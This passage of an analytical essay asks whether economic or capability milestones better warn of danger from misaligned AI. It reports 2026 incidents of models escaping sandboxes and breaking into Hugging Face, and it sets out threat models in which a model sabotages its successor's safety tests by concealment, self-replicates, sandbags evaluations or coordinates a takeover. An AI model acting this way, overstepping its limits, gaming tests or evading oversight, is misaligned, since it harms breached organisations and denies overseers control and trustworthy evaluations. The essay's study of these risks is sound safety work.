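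GPT-6.1 Astra is a different kind of case because OpenAI held it back before anyone reported that it had caused harm. The company had planned to release it in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests. OpenAI says only that it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to businesses and developers on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

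| Event | Models | Released by then? | Economic effect by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview withheld from general sale, April | Claude Mythos Preview | Only to selected security partners | Small, mainly repairs to software |
| Hugging Face breach, July | Mainly an internal research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol | The research model no, GPT-5.6 Sol yes | No sales of the research model; GPT-5.6 Sol contributed to OpenAI's revenue |
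| Three organizations breached, disclosed in July | Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model | The internal model no; for the others it depends on the date of each breach | No sales of the internal model |
| Escape during training, September | An unnamed research model | No | No sales |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back, autumn | GPT-6.1 Astra | No | No sales, though its predecessor GPT-6 Astra was on the market |

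A research model that is never sold can still have an economic effect. It may help write the code or training data for a product that earns a great deal, and nobody outside the company could tell how much of that income was due to the model.

### How far the incidents support the argument

The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents show that models can take unauthorized action before release. Both companies admitted this, which brought them bad publicity, and Hugging Face detected the intrusion by OpenAI's models before OpenAI knew they were responsible. The known cases may be a minority. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 incidents public by the time of the lawsuit. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the larger figure counts cases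 the company reported, not confirmed attacks, and no court has yet tested the claims.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to calling the July models "rogue". Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes her argument that people are confusing autonomy with a faulty reward function, on a task the AI "was directed and given access to do". OpenAI had given the models a hacking test and made them less likely to refuse it. The same models might not have carried out the attack with their ordinary refusals in place.

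A model that breaks into another company to improve its score counts as misaligned because it is pursuing an aim its developer didn't intend, whether the cause was a bad reward or something stranger. Testing with reduced refusals is also less of an excuse than it seems. A developer can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to hack, so laboratories will keep running their strongest models in this state, which customers will rarely see.

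The incidents do not show that any of these models could cause a catastrophe. Hugging Face contained the July intrusion and reported no effect on other models, datasets or packages that its customers use. Breaking into one technology company falls far short of disabling a power grid or resisting a government trying to shut the system down. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agents were trying to gain lasting power.

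Astra is better evidence about capability, although it took no part in the breach. In August, before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in its safety framework. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI paused work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. By early September it had confirmed that Astra was at the critical level and begun rolling it out. OpenAI therefore judged that Astra might have a very dangerous skill before selling it, but kept the model private for only about a month after that judgment.

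The incidents also don't show that AI becomes dangerous before it has any economic effect. The Business Times reported in August that OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $40 billion, and a source told Reuters that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Customers were paying these sums for models closely related to the ones that escaped. Christiano could fairly say he predicted this, since he expected slightly weaker systems to earn money before stronger ones became dangerous. Kokotajlo could answer that the revenue did not prevent the breaches or help anyone predict which model would commit them, and that the world economy was growing far too slowly to double in four years.

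Both would be right. The cases are evidence against the view that AI will misbehave only after it has transformed the economy, but they don't help much in predicting whether a takeover would come before or after rapid growth, because no model involved is known to have been capable of a takeover.

OpenAI later ran the recorded activity from July through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, which would have left ample time to stop them. The replay is a fair test of whether the monitors can recognize an old attack, but a replayed agent can't respond to being watched, and a more capable model might.

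Some people who work with newer models are more worried than these results suggest. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, those sources described internal models that hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations. Anonymous employees who speak to a reporter are probably more alarmed than their colleagues, so their views can't replace test results, but they have seen models that almost nobody else has.

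Exame reports that one option under discussion is to keep future frontier models inside the laboratories permanently. This would almost completely separate capability from direct economic effect, since the most capable systems would have no customers. But an Anthropic spokesperson commented that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), similarly warns that risks are now emerging during development.

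### AI that does AI research

The case for early danger is strongest if models are already doing much of the work of building their successors. Kahn reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 "agent-workdays of effort" for every workday of human labor. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since the company began counting in January 2025. Several teams had stopped holding office hours for colleagues' technical problems because agents now handled most of them.

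Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September post, Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, though still under human supervision.

All these figures are self-reported, and the companies chose what to count. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. OpenAI's 3.1 measures effort, not results, although Kahn's article first describes it as research output. If a day of an agent's effort is worth as much as a day of a person's, the agents raise OpenAI's research labor to 4.1 times what its staff could supply, but if it is worth a tenth as much, they raise it to only 1.31 times. Even four times the labor might not produce four times the progress, because experiments may still have to wait for chips. The share of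 code written by a model is no better a measure, since it can include thousands of lines that no person would have bothered to write.

OpenAI also reports that more than half of the tasks its agents completed successfully in four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and that researchers hand over very little high-level planning. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

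These limits matter more for some threats than for others. A system that can't plan a research program is unlikely to run an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves too fast for people to keep control. But sabotage doesn't require that ability, since an agent that writes training code or checks test results already has an opportunity to tamper with them. More human review would help only if the reviewers understood what they were approving.

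### Would the accounts give it away?

An economist might reply that no laboratory can build such a system unnoticed. It has to buy chips and electricity, rent or build data centers, and hire people who can use them. If agents are doing more of the research, someone must also pay to run them. This spending would appear while the dangerous model was still private, so economic data might still serve as a warning.

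OpenAI's spending on agents shows how small a mark a laboratory's internal use of AI might leave on the economy. Its median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run agents, and researchers at the 90th percentile were using upwards of $7,000. If a laboratory had 2,000 researchers who each used $2,000 a day, 250 days a year, it would spend $1 billion a year. That is a lot for a research department but about 0.003% of a $30 trillion economy. A hundredfold increase would bring it to only a third of 1%.

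Analysts could look at data on individual companies instead of the national economy. Chip purchases are much easier to see at that level, and they come early because a developer needs the chips before it can train a model. But the developer can use the same chips to serve customers, train a new model or run research agents. If a laboratory moved half its computers from serving customers to its own research, its sales might fall just as its most dangerous work sped up, and an investor could easily mistake the lower sales for failure.

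Hiring is just as ambiguous. A laboratory might hire fewer junior researchers because agents can do their work, or because it is short of money. It might also hire more, because agents make each researcher more productive.

Laboratories do leave traces, but these reveal less than the reply implies. Governments can tell from spending which few companies are able to train a very capable model, and therefore where to look, but not whether the model deceives its monitors or what its developer has connected it to.

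Mathematics has revealed more than accounting about what unreleased models can do. An unreleased research version of Claude helped the mathematician Levent Alpöge present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Exame reports that the communities behind the proof-checking software Lean and its library Mathlib said they had formally verified the proof. This was strong public evidence of the model's abilities, and the work had no measurable effect on economic output. But Anthropic allowed the work to become known, and a company that wanted to hide a capability would not publish such results.

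Better evidence has to come from inside AI developers. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report in detail how far they have automated AI research, because the researchers think this automation may be a leading indicator of faster progress. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) also calls for specific public and confidential disclosures. Both proposals rely on developers to report accurately, so outsiders would still need a way to check the reports.

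OpenAI announced in November that four outside organizations would place "embedded assessors" in the company. Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but several researchers think the program falls far short of that, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the organizations seem to have permission to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack. For now, an OpenAI employee can give a model access to messages that the assessors aren't allowed to see. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

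## Which kind of milestone can say what a misaligned system must be able to do?

Even an assessor who could read every message inside an AI company would need a list of abilities to test for, because sales and growth figures are almost no help in judging an unreleased model. A capability-defined milestone can provide that list, but only if someone has worked out which abilities a particular threat requires. The usual definitions of AGI and transformative AI don't identify those abilities, because they were written for other purposes.

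### The "category error"

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI with this effect would matter enormously, but they argue that outperforming people at work is a property of the state of the world. It depends at least as much on other inventions and on how far organizations choose to integrate AI as on the AI itself. They therefore call it "a category error" to test a system alone in a laboratory and ask whether it outperforms people at their jobs.

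Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of medical researchers, who run large experiments on people. They think society should not and will not let an AI do this by itself. Without that permission, an AI can't do the researcher's job, however much it knows about medicine.

This argument is strong against definitions that count realized impact and weaker against those that count potential impact. A tester can ask a model to draft a contract and compare the draft with a lawyer's, and the result is a fact about the model. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody can convincingly simulate the complexity of real work, so people won't know whether a system could automate that work until they have tried it everywhere. Their objection is that testing is impractical, not that the definition makes a category error, and it applies to capability definitions as well.

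The complaint is weaker for some harms than for jobs, because developers can build a fairly faithful copy of a computer network but not of a hospital full of patients.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who are firm critics of AI milestones, conclude that people can recognize AGI only in retrospect. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, whose explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had reached its goal. However, they want early warning of one specific danger, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They note that AGI definitions don't capture this danger, because a system could count as AGI while being far from able to improve itself, or could improve itself while being far from AGI.

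### What "transformative AI has arrived" leaves out

Someone who knows only that transformative AI has arrived can't infer whether any AI system is able to plot against its operators. The AI might be a collection of programs that design proteins and materials well enough to transform medicine and manufacturing, though none of them can read an email. Or it might be a single model that writes software, runs offices and negotiates contracts. Only the single model could plausibly plot against its operators.

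A collection of narrow programs could plausibly transform the economy. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) notes that tasks such as translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to require a system that plans, at least at the level machines had then reached. Firms may also prefer specialized systems, just as factories prefer specialized workers. An economy could therefore automate a great deal of work without building many systems able to seek power. Carlsmith doesn't predict this outcome and lists several pressures against it, but its possibility means that economic transformation doesn't by itself imply that AI systems can seek power.

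Carlsmith also objects to the order of events. If AI disempowered all of humanity, that would be a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, so no AI takeover can happen without transformative AI. But the transformation would be "the result, not the cause" of the takeover. He adds that disempowerment doesn't require the economy to grow at any particular rate.

### How to derive a prerequisite

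People have made many lists of worrying abilities. METR, for example, reports early signs of autonomy, deception, persuasion, scheming and skill at AI research, all of which could help a system undermine human control. Such a list is a reasonable place to start, but it doesn't show which abilities a given threat requires, or how much of each, so one has to work that out from the threat itself.

In this method, an analyst writes the threat as a series of events, lists what each event requires, and crosses out whatever people, tools or circumstances would already supply. The analyst then devises a test for each remaining ability.

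Suppose the threat is that a misaligned model, which a laboratory uses as a programming assistant, corrupts the safety tests for its successor.

| Event | What it requires | What the laboratory already supplies | What the model must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gets the job of editing the tests | Access to the code and skill as a programmer | The access, because researchers want the help | Ordinary programming skill |
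| It recognizes a chance to influence its successor | Knowledge of what the tests are for and who reads the results | Part of this, in documents the model can read | The ability to work out its own situation |
| It changes the tests so that they miss a fault | A change that looks correct to an expert | Tools for writing and running code | Expertise in how the tests work |
| Nobody notices until the successor is in use | A way past reviewers and monitors | Nothing | Concealment |

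Programming skill is a prerequisite for this harm, but almost every new model has it, so detecting it in another model is not a useful warning. The informative tests measure abilities that models have only partly, such as working out their own situation and concealing what they do. The table has no row for growth, customers or general intelligence.

The crossing-out step is easy to get wrong. Someone who forgot that researchers give the model access might add "can break into the laboratory's servers" to the list, and then wait for the model to gain an ability that the threat doesn't require.

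Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes a version of this method company policy. The company's staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then define a "critical capability level" as "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess to do so". Because the set is minimal, it excludes abilities such as writing extremely good novels, which Amodei included in his definition of powerful AI.

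Past cases can help with the first two steps. For Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), researchers studied at least ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years and divided each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final actions. For each attack, one or two experts estimated what each phase had cost, and the researchers estimated how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. If one phase accounted for nearly all the cost, a model good at that phase would matter far more than one good at the others. Nobody can do the same for an AI takeover, because there are no past cases. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its scenarios for automated AI research have the same problem, and it doesn't try to quantify their effects.

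Most catastrophes could happen in more than one way. If one route requires situational awareness and stealth, and another requires hacking, self-replication and stealth, then only stealth is a prerequisite for the catastrophe as a whole. A model's inability to replicate itself rules out only the second route. It therefore makes sense to list the required capabilities separately for each route, and to treat the catastrophe as possible once a model has all the capabilities on any one list.

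### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith examines the argument that misaligned AI systems will seek power and permanently disempower almost everyone by 2070. He describes the systems in question by three conditions:

- Advanced capability. The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, political or military strategy, hacking and persuasion.
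- Agentic planning. The system makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness. Those models are good enough to represent, fairly accurately, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

Each condition rules out some systems. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, makes plans but has no strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the game. A thermostat isn't an agentic planner because it doesn't plan at all, and a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't one either, unless it wrote the plan to further some objective of its own.

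The conditions on planning and awareness follow from the threat. In the argument Carlsmith examines, a system seeks power because power would help it achieve its objectives. Only a system that has objectives, makes plans and understands what power is good for would seek power for this reason. A system that lacked one of these might still do great damage, but Carlsmith expects such damage to be easier to contain, since a system that doesn't seek power won't resist when people try to stop it.

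Carlsmith says he leans toward conditions that are necessary for danger rather than sufficient, and so includes some systems that may not be very threatening. He hasn't heard of a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient, and he doubts that one exists. His own estimates imply that these conditions are far from sufficient. He gave a 65% chance that systems meeting them would be possible and affordable by 2070, but originally only about a 5% chance of the catastrophe, which implies about an 8% chance of catastrophe if the systems become possible and affordable. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, which would raise the 8% to more than 15% if the 65% stayed the same.

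Carlsmith's conditions describe a system, but his definition is mixed because he chooses the tasks by the power they bring in today's world. Hacking brings power because banks and electric grids run on flawed software. If engineers fixed most of the flaws, a model with the same skill might no longer meet the condition. Carlsmith accepts that how much power a task brings can change dramatically as society and technology change, and he calls his standard imprecise.

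The milestone here depends on how vulnerable the world is, whereas transformative AI depends on how widely people have adopted AI. A laboratory can account for this by listing the tasks that matter now and reviewing the list every year. It couldn't simply freeze the list, as Karnofsky did with the jobs of 2016, because a misaligned system would face the defenses of its own time.

Agentic planning is harder to test than to define. Carlsmith explicitly doesn't assume that people can easily tell whether a system is planning, and he leaves the question open for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. To test for strategic awareness, a tester can ask a model what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. But a correct answer doesn't show that the model uses this knowledge in its plans, which Carlsmith also requires.

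*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restates Carlsmith's conditions and adds situational awareness as a precondition. A system with situational awareness knows that it is an AI system and whether it is in training or in use. Testers can examine situational awareness more directly than planning.

### Karnofsky's many copies

An AI system might not have to outperform the best humans at anything. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He sets aside why they would want to and assumes that they coordinate to overthrow humanity.

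His numbers come from Cotra's report on biological anchors, with transformative AI arriving in about 2036. He assumes that training the model takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing power that trained the model could then run it for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

or about 300 million years. So the developer could run roughly 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 1,000 times the number of people who work for Google and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers, and do research that lets each computer run more copies.

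The result depends on training a model taking far more computing power than running a copy. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing power and training needed the same amount, the developer could run only 3 million copies. Amodei more recently estimated that by about 2027, the computers that trained a model could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. One million such copies would do as much work as 10 million to 100 million people, which is below Karnofsky's figure but far more people than any company employs.

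*analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a self-described non-specialist post, questions whether hundreds of millions of new workers would be useful outside certain sectors, or whether people would know how to manage them. It still finds Karnofsky's conclusion plausible, because it doesn't regard the number of copies as critical. If the number isn't critical, the argument requires each copy to be capable of more than human-level office work.

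Karnofsky's account suggests that the copies would also need to be capable of coordination, persuasion and deception, all at levels that some people reach. He concedes that people could make a takeover harder by switching off the servers. He answers that a large population of AI systems could probably find some way to protect itself, for instance by recruiting human allies or by hiding what the servers were really doing. He calls this part necessarily speculative, and such a plan might not work, but trying it would still require those skills.

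The number of copies depends on who controls the computers, so it is not an ability of the system. Karnofsky expects companies to run huge numbers of copies because doing so is profitable. In that case the systems don't need to be able to acquire computers, because people have already supplied them. He also considers a world in which people deliberately run very few copies. The threat then requires more abilities, because a single system would need to be good enough at hacking to get onto servers and make its own copies.

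Karnofsky's argument also makes Carlsmith's first condition harder to apply. Carlsmith allows one "system" to consist of many smaller systems working together, so 300 million copies might jointly outperform the best human scientists even though no single copy could. Testing one copy would then not show whether the combined system meets the condition.

### Can a model replicate itself?

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results from RepliBench, a set of tests for the abilities a model would need to copy itself across the internet. The institute divides the threat into obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, getting a copy to run on it, and keeping that copy running. The tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing time from a cloud provider.

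RepliBench contains 20 evaluations, and the institute tracked 11 of them over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The five top-scoring models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to get copies running and to keep access. The institute thought the models of 2025 were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several actions in sequence undetected.

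A 60% success rate on separate tasks says little about the chance of completing the whole sequence. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time at each of two early stages and 30% of the time at each of two later ones, which averages 60%. If it gets one attempt at each stage, its chance of completing all four is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 7%

If it can try each stage up to five times without anyone stopping it, its chance of success rises to 69%. That chance therefore depends heavily on whether someone notices the failed attempts.

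The same arithmetic explains why a capability can seem to appear suddenly. If the model's success rate at each of the two later stages rose from 30% to 80%, its average score would rise from 60% to 85%, but its chance of completing the sequence in one attempt would go from 7% to 52%.

Self-replication is a prerequisite in Karnofsky's scenario with few AI copies, but not in the one with many, where companies run the copies. The model that corrupts its successor's tests doesn't need to self-replicate either, because it never leaves the laboratory.

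### Stealth and situational awareness

Google DeepMind has tested for the abilities in the laboratory case. Its Gemini 3 Pro report summarizes a 2025 paper by Phuong and colleagues, which considers how a misaligned model could cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. They argued that to do any of these, a model would need "basic situational awareness and top human-level stealth". Situational awareness here means being able to find and use relevant details of the setting the model runs in, and stealth means being able to get around oversight.

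The paper introduced 11 tests of situational awareness and five of stealth. In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported results for all the situational awareness tests and four of the stealth tests. Gemini 3 Pro had passed three and one of them, respectively. The company concluded that the model had not reached its thresholds for misalignment, which it still described as exploratory.

If Phuong and colleagues are right that the harm requires both abilities, a model that clearly lacks either one can't cause it by these three routes. Assessors need conclusions like this, and no growth figure could support one. But the scores are coarse, since one more success would have doubled the stealth result. And three passes out of 11 don't show whether a model has "basic" situational awareness unless someone has decided how many passes that takes.

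In April 2026, Google DeepMind turned the two abilities into a formal threshold. A model reaches it when its situational awareness and its ability to get around basic oversight by stealth are good enough that the company "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards. This requires less stealth than a top human expert has. Because uncertainty is enough to trigger the threshold, the burden of proof falls on those who think the model is safe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the policy, argues that the definition could be more precise. The criticism is fair, since two careful testers with the same results could disagree about what the company can rule out.

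The published scores are for a model from 2025, so they don't show the limits of newer ones. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI learned of it only afterwards. The incident wasn't a test of stealth, and the agents were eventually caught, but models that could do this have probably made some progress on such tests.

### What a list of abilities can miss

A list of abilities covers only the paths to harm its writers thought of. Google DeepMind's method starts from the main *foreseeable* paths, so a system might lack every listed ability and still cause a catastrophe by a path nobody foresaw, using abilities nobody tested.

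Developers can reduce this problem by revising their lists, and Google DeepMind promises to review its framework at least once a year. Many routes also require some of the same abilities. For example, a system usually has to avoid notice if people would stop it once they understood what it was doing, so a test of stealth offers some protection even against routes that nobody has described. But a system that people trusted completely might not need to hide. A system's failure on a test can rule out a particular route, but not every route.

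Tests can also underestimate what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute compared models in a minimal setup with agents built on the best outside scaffolds, which are programs that give a model tools and help it divide up work. In late 2024, scaffolding raised the average success rate on a set of software tasks by almost 40%. A tester who used the minimal setup would have missed a gain that a customer or an attacker might find.

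A more worrying possibility is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The institute confirmed that models can do this when told to, and its detection methods were less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task. It also searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests for models that had sandbagged unprompted. It found no model reasoning openly about underperforming, but in a few cases models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. Because the search relied on what the models wrote, it could have missed a model that underperformed without writing that it meant to.

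Other errors exaggerate a model's ability. RepliBench's tasks are simpler than the real actions, and Google DeepMind points out that multiple-choice questions about biology test knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for an attack. For a prerequisite, these errors are less serious than underestimates, because they lead the developer to take precautions too early rather than too late.

Google DeepMind allows for underestimates by setting an alert threshold somewhat below each critical level. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the first version of the company's hacking benchmark, but completed none of the 13 in the second version from start to finish. The company judged that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. A margin like this is sensible, but the company has to guess how fast models will improve and how much the tests miss to choose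 its size. The framework therefore lets the company test more often, or move the threshold, if progress is faster than expected.

Separate tests may also miss abilities that are moderate individually but dangerous together. Suppose a laboratory scores hacking, persuasion and planning out of 100 and raises an alarm when any score reaches 80. A model that scored 75 on all three wouldn't trigger the alarm, but one that scored 85 on hacking and 10 on the others would. Yet the first model might complete a long attack, while the second might never get past the planning.

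The best remedy is to test the whole route in a single test, as well as each ability it requires. This is expensive and risky, since the attack on Hugging Face began during such a test. A cheaper remedy is to set the threshold scores together, so that a model with strong planning triggers the alarm at a lower hacking score.

None of these objections favors an impact definition as a prerequisite. An assessor who relied on a finding that transformative AI has not arrived would also miss an unforeseen route, and would have no test to improve.

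### What impact definitions do better

Someone who defines AI by its effects doesn't have to guess what kind of AI will have them. Karnofsky gave this as his reason for wanting an inclusive term. He thought systems that lacked many human abilities might bring different risks and benefits from those of a superintelligence, and that these would still deserve attention. His forecast also relied on there being many possible paths to transformative AI, some of which wouldn't require machines to replicate most functions of the human brain.

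One of his examples was AI that speeds up a few important areas of science but remains limited elsewhere. Another was AI that could dramatically improve surveillance by interpreting data that would otherwise take many people to read. A list of human-like abilities would probably have excluded both. For a grantmaker deciding whether AI deserved attention at all, excluding them would have been a worse mistake than using a vague term.

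The same openness helps someone check a list of prerequisites. For each way AI might transform society, they can ask what could go wrong and whether the list has a test for it. Karnofsky's surveillance system, for example, might not meet Carlsmith's conditions, because it might make no plans and have no objectives. It could still help a government suppress all opposition permanently. A laboratory that tested only for misaligned power-seeking would have no reason to flag this system. It would need a separate threat model in which a human government seeks power.

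## Do capability definitions carry deployment assumptions too?

A laboratory that tests a model's hacking ability has to decide whether to connect it to the internet and how many attempts and how much computing time to allow. These choices can change the result. A capability-defined milestone therefore depends on how people set up the model, much as an impact-defined milestone depends on how widely they adopt it.

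### Capability and power

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor define capability as "the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly" and power as "the ability to modify the environment". They call capability an intrinsic property of an AI system, whereas power, in their view, depends on the environment in which people choose to let the system operate. A model might be capable of running a power station but have no power over one because nobody has connected it.

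They think that warnings about AGI often confuse the two. They argue that, once the two are separated, there is no reason to expect a point in AI development after which humanity can no longer stay in control. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes from their longer essay, they use the same distinction to deny that "superintelligent" AI would make human labor unnecessary. They expect people to spend a growing share of their working time controlling AI.

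Their main example is Amodei's definition of "powerful AI". It begins with skills, such as proving unsolved theorems, then lists things a system can do only if people give it access, such as ordering materials. The table separates skill from access for their examples and for two other parts of his definition.

| Part of Amodei's definition | Skill it requires | Access it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and difficult codebases | Mathematics, writing, programming | Little beyond computing time |
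| Take actions on the internet, order materials | Choosing the right actions | A connection, accounts and money |
| Direct experiments, give directions to people | Research skill, clear instructions | A laboratory and people who will cooperate |
| Watch and make videos | Understanding and producing video | Files and software |
| Work alone for days or weeks | Staying on course through a long task | Permission to work without review |
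| Run as millions of copies | None beyond those of a single copy | A data center whose owner runs them |

Narayanan and Kapoor count ordering materials, directing experiments and making videos as power. They are right about ordering materials, since a model can't buy anything without an account. But making a video is a skill, and directing an experiment takes both skill and access, so the definition mixes the two.

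The definition of powerful AI combines skills with access requirements, which matters if a laboratory uses it as a milestone. Suppose a model has every skill in the definition, but its developer keeps it offline. The model doesn't meet the definition, but it would as soon as an employee gave it an internet connection and a company credit card. A laboratory that waited for the milestone before building its safeguards would then have no time left to build them. To get any warning, the laboratory would have to drop the access requirements and test only the skills.

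### Is capability intrinsic?

Testing skills alone is hard because many skills depend on tools. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, imagine a more competent version of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025 that can search the web and run code. Language models are mediocre chess players at best, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect this one to be superhuman because it would download a chess engine. Without internet access, the same model would be mediocre again.

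One could reply that the intrinsic capability is to play superhuman chess *given an internet connection*, and that the model keeps this capability even when it is offline. That is reasonable, but the connection is then part of the statement. A full statement of a capability has the form

system S does task X with tools T and budget B at success rate p

where the budget covers the time, money and attempts that the system may use. If any of these is missing, two people can agree about every test result and still disagree about what the model can do. Suppose a model finds a way into a certain server in 2% of its attempts. With a budget of one attempt, it will almost certainly fail. With 100 independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%.

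*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines capability as the targets a system can reach within given budgets of work and limits on input, so its definition includes some of these conditions. It treats assistance separately, as a change in the input that reduces the work needed or improves performance within the budget. For example, a tester assists the model by naming the file that contains a flaw in the prompt, and the model's success would then overstate what it could do alone.

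Philosophers distinguish a general ability from the ability to do something in particular circumstances. A surgeon stuck in an elevator still has the general ability to remove an appendix but can't remove one there. Similarly, a model keeps its general ability to write malware even if a filter blocks every piece it writes, although the model and the filter together can't deliver any. A thief who copied the model without the filter could get malware from it.

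On a standard philosophical analysis, a model has a general ability if there is *some* set of conditions in which it reliably succeeds. General ability therefore depends on conditions, even if nobody has listed them, and may not be the intrinsic property that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines capabilities as what a system can do under ideal conditions, when testers have drawn out its best performance and given it enough resources. Someone still has to decide what ideal conditions may include, because if they include a chess engine, a program that does nothing except start other programs counts as a superhuman chess player.

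A success can also be misleading, because a model that names the flaw in a program may only be repeating a report from its training data. A tester can check by moving the flaw to another part of the program. The answer should then change, unless the model is repeating the report, in which case it will probably give the same answer as before.

A model that refuses to write malware may still be able to write it, because training a model to refuse often changes how frequently it attempts a task much more than how well it performs when it tries. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks a prerequisite capability.

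### Two scores on one day

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. A harness is the software that shows the model each position in a game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reports both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

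With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its private reasoning between requests, and a feature called compaction condenses long histories so the model can keep using them. The table shows Astra's scores at four reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
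|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the harness accounts for the gap, since Astra did far better with the Provider Adapter at every setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. A bigger budget doesn't explain the gap either, because the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000. Astra would therefore have met a milestone of 90% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter but missed it with the Standard harness.

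People who overlooked the harness also misjudged how fast AI had improved. TNW admits that its own coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra scored nearly 13 times as high on that comparison, but eight times as high when both models used the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement.

OpenAI had objected to the harness before Astra came out. In July, it reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that retaining the model's reasoning and turning on compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Without those settings, the model had to work out each game from scratch at every move. The objection is fair, despite OpenAI's interest in a higher score, because OpenAI uses the same settings in its own products.

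ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because the Standard harness compares models from different companies on equal terms, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. For a threat model, the higher score usually matters more, for the same reason that testers should try the best scaffolds. A break-in that lasts for days may depend on remembering which approaches have already failed, so a test that discards the model's reasoning could badly underestimate the danger.

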